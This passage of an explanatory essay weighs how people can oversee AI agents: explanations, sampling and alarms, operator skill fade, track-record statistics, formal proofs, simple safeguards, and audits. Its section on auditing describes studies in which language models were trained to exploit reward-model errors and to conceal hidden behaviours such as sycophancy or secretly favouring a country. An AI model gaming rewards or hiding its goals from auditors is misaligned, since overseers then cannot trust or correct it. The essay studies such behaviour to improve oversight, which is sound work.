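| A random 5% | 29 minutes | 5% | Nearly all rare errors |
| Flagged decisions | 29 minutes | 90% | Errors that don't set off an alarm |

A person who reads the random sample would find one error about every ten weeks, after the agent had made roughly 20. Sampling is better for estimating how often the agent is wrong. Even so, three weeks of samples without an error would only show with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in 100 is wrong.

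The alarm finds 18 times as many errors for the same reading time, but only about one alarm in 56 points to a real error. An operator who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss a real one. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) warns that a continuous stream of alerts can overwhelm operators and delay their responses. Alarms also depend on somebody having predicted what errors would look like, so a company that relies on them still needs to sample the decisions that didn't set one off.

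Sharma and Pursiainen would divide the work according to how serious the consequences of each action are. A machine could balance loads within milliseconds by itself, while a person would have to approve actions such as restoring service or reconfiguring the network. This directs explanations to a few decisions that matter, but it makes the agent less autonomous because it has to wait for approval.

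Alternatively, another AI could read the explanations for the overseer. Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton (2024), in *Mediating Explainer for Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose an intermediary that collects explanations from several agents and adapts them to the overseer's needs and available time. Nobody had tested the idea when they proposed it, and they acknowledge that people would have to decide whether to trust the intermediary.

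If the grid agent gives a false reason, the assistant may repeat it in its summary. An assistant built on the same language model as the agent may also miss the same problems. Summaries can introduce new errors too. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models improved the quality of clinicians' documentation, but that roughly 26–36% of it still contained factual errors. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of the summaries with the original explanations, and a sample of the explanations with the agent's behaviour.

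It may sometimes be better to let the AI decide alone than to have overseers read its explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people working on visual reasoning tasks gained mainly from the AI's prediction, with no significant difference between the kinds of extra information they received. Letting the AI handle selected cases alone would have produced better results, according to the paper's calculations. This saves attention, but somebody still has to choose the cases correctly.

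### Who can still judge the reasons?

The professionals in these experiments mostly still did the work themselves, an advantage that overseers will gradually lose if agents take over. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that an experienced operator who only monitors an automated process may become an inexperienced one, because skills fade without use. She also pointed out that the first generation of operators who monitor relies on skills learned from manual work, which later generations won't have.

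If a tenth of the grid company's operators leave each year, more than half will have been replaced after seven years. Their successors may never have relieved an overload by hand. If the agent's explanation is that it opened the tie so the two routes would share the load equally, they could find this convincing and not notice that the city's supply had become less secure.

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very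 experienced ones.

The experiment didn't measure whether skills fade, but it gives an idea of what an organisation could lose if its experts left. Even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Overseers of a good agent would meet errors far less often than the 12 in 40 here, and might be less alert to them.

Explanations may not suit new and experienced overseers equally. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports on research led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that the benefits and risks of AI explanations in diagnosing skin disease depended on the user's expertise. A company therefore can't assume that explanations tested on its current staff will work for their successors.

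The grid company could slow the loss by having each operator practise for an hour a week on recorded or simulated situations. Operators would decide what to do before seeing the agent's decision and its reasons, and then find out what would have happened. This would take 24 operators a total of 24 hours a week, compared with 67 hours to read all of one agent's explanations. If the agent is wrong in enough of the situations, the company can also measure how many of the agent's errors its operators still catch.

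## Could testing, proof and records take the place of explanation?

If explanations help overseers so little, a company might do better to spend its money on showing that the agent works. It could test the agent for longer, prove that it can't break certain rules, keep good records and pay outsiders to look for faults. Some philosophers and engineers think such evidence is a better basis for trust than an explanation.

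### Remedies that nobody could explain

Critics of the requirement argue that testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy, and that rejecting a more accurate system because it is opaque can lead to deaths. Their examples often come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century without being sure why it works. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

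Testing can miss a fault in a model, though, if the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. Caruana and colleagues described such a case in 2015. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died, and models trained on the records learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. More records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern. If a hospital had used these predictions to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. Researchers noticed the problem because a set of readable rules learned from the same data included one that linked asthma to lower risk.

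The critics can answer that nobody should use a system for a purpose it wasn't tested for, and that a trial of sending patients home would have exposed the error. That is true, but the trial would have harmed some patients before exposing it.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue more generally, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, that doctors are justified in believing an algorithm's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one whose results are trustworthy most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm and includes comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, tests of robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

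They also argue that post-hoc explanations only move the problem. If a second program draws a heat map of what the first one did, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program. This objection is fair for an untested heat map, but weaker for rules that themselves run the system, or for an explanation that engineers have checked by changing the controller's internal numbers.

Durán and Jongsma concede that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They also concede that a reliable result is not enough to justify acting on it. Given the same correct warning that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because of the side effects.

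In a later paper, *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that reliability is more than a track record. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Durán argues that this score doesn't justify calling anyone a criminal, because good science must also support the method. But people can reject the classifier on these grounds only if they know that it judges by faces, which its makers announced. The owners of the invented grid can't raise a similar objection, because they don't know that their controller judges by the temperature.

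Disagreements are even harder for this view to handle. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) finds that the view can't currently settle what a doctor should do when a system's recommendation differs from the doctor's own judgment. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%, their errors are independent, and there are only two options. They would disagree in 14% of cases, and the system would be right in 68% of those. A doctor who always deferred would still be wrong in about a third of the disagreements, and a good explanation might help identify which ones.

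### Do people explain themselves any better?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold machines to a standard people don't meet. People are often mistaken about their own motives. A loan officer may decide largely on a first impression, such as whether the applicant is well dressed, and then sincerely give other reasons. Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to demands that it describe the machine's inner workings. They would accept the kind of reasons people give each other, which refer to beliefs and aims.

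Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but replies that their opacity is stable and fairly uniform. Human judgement evolved slowly in similar environments, while developers build AI systems quickly, from different data and for different goals. An experienced shift manager can be confident that no operator would ignore an overload because the evening was warm, but nobody can assume that about a learned controller. A company might also install the same controller on 50 grids, where one strange behaviour would affect them all. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, but only for two kinds of situation.

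Hill seems to have the stronger argument in this dispute, but it gets weaker as people gain experience with a particular kind of agent. He grants that if AI changed as slowly as people do, and its hidden processes were as predictable as theirs, there might be no relevant difference left between the two.

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) also asks for weapons to be predictable. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on a radar station's signals. A soldier needs to know when the missile will work and when it won't, but doesn't need an explanation of its behaviour. For opaque weapons, Wood thinks training people and machines together matters more than explanation, and compares this with how soldiers work with animals. An explanation could even make soldiers careless by suggesting that mistakes are unlikely.

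Wood accepts that explanations are useful to designers and to people investigating unexpected behaviour, but this doesn't settle how people can predict what an opaque machine will do. A missile that follows one kind of signal can surprise its users in few ways, but predictions about a learned controller have to rest mostly on tests.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want the whole field to move in this direction. They propose that qualified experts certify systems by checking predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about how the systems work inside. They criticize only post-hoc explanations and exempt models that are interpretable by design.

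### How long must an agent run without failing?

A clean record supports only a limited claim about how rare failures are. Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

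p ≈ 3/n

If a system has had no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials. A medical agent that renewed 1,000 prescriptions without harming anyone could still be harming up to three patients in 1,000. The ENEOS controller first ran its distillation column for 35 days, or 840 hours. If each hour counts as a trial and nothing went wrong, the record is compatible with a failure every 280 hours, or about every 12 days.

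Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million hours takes three million hours without a failure, which is about 340 years. A hundred identical agents could do it in 3.4 years if their failures were independent. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

Testing would take far too long to show that aircraft software is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average for one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program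 would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft standard, and it would take some 340,000 years just to discover the last fault.

Track records work much better for common failures. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) expresses the reduction as a percentage. Together, the two figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with an expected 1,026 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This is strong evidence, and gathering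 it didn't require anyone to explain the cars' decisions.

The average may hide local differences, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin. The record is also much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if none of the 271 million miles had involved a fatal crash, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. American traffic as a whole has roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a record with no fatal crashes would barely distinguish Waymo from ordinary traffic.

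### Simulated centuries

Simulation can shorten the wait. The grid agent makes 12 decisions an hour, so three million hours contain 36 million decisions. If a computer can simulate and check each one in a tenth of a second, it will finish in six weeks.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that fast computers have made such testing feasible, but they point out that engineers then have to trust the software that generates the test situations and whatever judges the answers. If the simulator draws its evenings from the records that trained the controller, every overload will come with cold weather, and the controller that responds to cold will pass all 36 million tests. It could then fail in the first summer after residents buy air conditioners, when demand starts to peak on hot evenings.

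The formula assumes that p stays the same, so a change in the weather, in customers' habits or in the agent itself makes the earlier record weaker evidence. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend a practice from car safety standards, in which engineers define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. This helps only if they define the conditions well. The records include evenings at 25°C and evenings at 300 MW but none with both, so a monitor that checks temperature and demand separately won't detect that the combination is new.

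A reliability requirement can also be so strict that no possible evidence could show a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini note that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B 20 years earlier. They would prefer regulators to admit what testing can't show, so that society can decide openly whether to accept a weaker requirement or do without the system.

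### What engineers can prove about a controller

A proof can cover every case at once, including cases that no test would have tried. Suppose the grid controller is simple enough to write down. It opens the tie whenever this score is above zero:

score = 0.05 × (F − 160) − 0.1 × (T − 10)

F is the flow on South–City in megawatts and T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. An engineer wants to prove that the controller opens the tie at every flow from 165 to 192 MW, the range of overloads that opening the tie can clear, and at every temperature from −10 to 35°C. The lowest score, at 165 MW and 35°C, is 0.05 × 5 − 0.1 × 25 = −2.25, so the claim is false, and the calculation shows that it fails on hot evenings. At 180 MW the score is 1.8 at 2°C but −0.5 at 25°C.

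The attempted proof reveals the fault, which did not appear in 36 million simulated decisions. The engineer only has to require the right action at every temperature, and doesn't need to suspect that temperature matters.

A neural network takes more work to verify. Verification software passes the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates the range of possible outputs. These ranges tend to grow too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, a program that treats the two terms of x − x separately will calculate a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. The software then has to split the inputs into smaller ranges and repeat the calculation, which takes longer for larger networks. Katz and colleagues proved properties of this kind in 2017 for collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

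This kind of proof is far out of reach for agents built on language models. They have billions of weights, and nobody can write down which renewals would be correct for every message a patient might send. Al-Refai and colleagues find that developers of agents for critical systems have so far made little use of formal verification, and that there are no guarantees of how the agents will behave when conditions change.

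### A simple safeguard beside a complex agent

Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by putting a small program between the agent and the equipment and proving how that program behaves. On the invented grid, this safeguard could calculate the flows each command would produce and block any command that would put a line above 160 MW. It could also call on the gas plant if a line had been overloaded for two minutes and the agent had done nothing. On a warm evening, the controller that responds to cold would fail to act, but the safeguard would call on the gas plant and keep the lines safe, even though nobody understood the controller.

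Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design a system with it in mind. A safeguard of this kind suits that advice because it can be very short. It may also support stronger claims about reliability than testing could. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a system's architecture can reduce the assessment to simple arithmetic. For an agent with a safeguard, the idea is:

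chance of a dangerous failure ≤ chance that the agent errs × chance that the safeguard is imperfect

Suppose the agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 evenings, and the assessors think there is a 1% chance that the safeguard contains a fault. A safeguard without faults stops every such mistake, and the assessors assume that a faulty one stops none. Dangerous mistakes then get past the safeguard on at most 1 in 100,000 evenings. Testing would need 300,000 evenings, or more than 800 years, to support the same figure.

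The multiplication is valid only if the agent is no more dangerous when the safeguard is faulty. If the same engineers misunderstood the grid when they built both, the result may be far too low. The safeguard also needs a safe action to fall back on. The grid has a gas plant, but some jobs, such as surgery, can't safely stop halfway.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, such proofs took so much expert work that few companies attempted them. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes fixing bugs first so that the property would hold. The proofs for one library, written for RISC-V chips, show that single-threaded test programs built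 from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

When Claude writes a proof, a small checking program confirms each step, so nobody has to understand how Claude found the proof or trust its account of it. Checking replaces explanation in this case, and a grid company could use such proofs for its safeguard, its logging software and the code that carries out commands. But the proofs apply to ordinary code and don't cover what a neural network has learned.

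Checking a proof also doesn't show whether anybody proved the right thing. A proof certifies that a program meets a specification, which people have to write in their own concepts. The safeguard above keeps every line within its limit, so its proof would hold on the evening when the agent left the city's supply one fault from a blackout. If engineers wrote the safeguard to keep the grid "secure" in their usual sense, meaning that it could withstand the loss of any one line, the gas plant would have to supply 140 MW that evening. A proof can't establish whether that security is worth the price, so the company has to decide. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

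### Searching a model for a hidden goal

Auditors can also question an agent, try unusual inputs and look for behaviour that its makers didn't intend. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested how much this depends on the auditors' access. They trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that the training had never rewarded.

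Four teams searched for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

This is weak evidence for looking inside models, though it is often cited for that purpose. Only four teams took part, and the three that won had the training data as well as the weights. Reading the data a model learned its goal from is a very good way to find the goal, and it doesn't involve explaining the model's decisions.

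In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too much to users or secretly favouring a country. They trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator then examined the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that didn't use the models' internals, especially those in which other models wrote many varied prompts. Tools that read the internals sometimes helped, but several that produced useful evidence on their own didn't improve the investigator's conclusions. Models that learned their behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than those that learned it from documents.

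So examining a model from outside can reveal more than the 2025 result suggests. But in both experiments, the researchers had planted something to find. A real auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden goal or one that the audit missed. The arithmetic of track records also applies to audits. If a behaviour appears in response to one prompt in a million, an auditor who chooses prompts at random needs about three million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

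### What each kind of evidence can find

| Evidence | Known hazards | Unforeseen hazards | Wrong goals or learned rules | Cause of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Yes, if failures are common | Only after they happen | Only if conditions bring them out | No |
| Proof and safeguards | Yes, in every case covered | Only if they break a stated rule | Only if they break a stated rule | Can rule some causes out |
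| Examination from outside | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often, by rerunning the agent |
| Records | Yes, afterwards | Only if somebody logged the right fields | Rarely | The sequence of events |
| Faithful explanation | Yes | If the reader recognises the danger | Yes, if it covers them | The agent's part in it |

The substitutes for explanation work best against hazards that somebody has already identified. For these, a proof or a safeguard is usually better than an explanation because it doesn't depend on a tired operator reading a message. Explanation has the clearest advantage when the agent has learned something that nobody thought to forbid. A list of the inputs that drive the controller would include the temperature, even if nobody had written a rule about it. But the reader has to recognize that using the temperature is a problem, and an explanation short enough to read may leave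 it out.

For investigating accidents, explanation and its alternatives are more evenly matched than they might seem. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an algorithm that searches a failed run for "necessary explanations", which are sets of elements whose removal would have avoided the failure. The search was efficient in tests on two driving simulators, one detailed and one simple.

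After a blackout on a warm evening, investigators could use such a search to identify the temperature as a cause without reading the network's weights, but the search would explain only that blackout. To learn at what temperature the controller stops reacting, or whether it treats other readings the same way, they would have to test it on many more evenings or examine the network itself.
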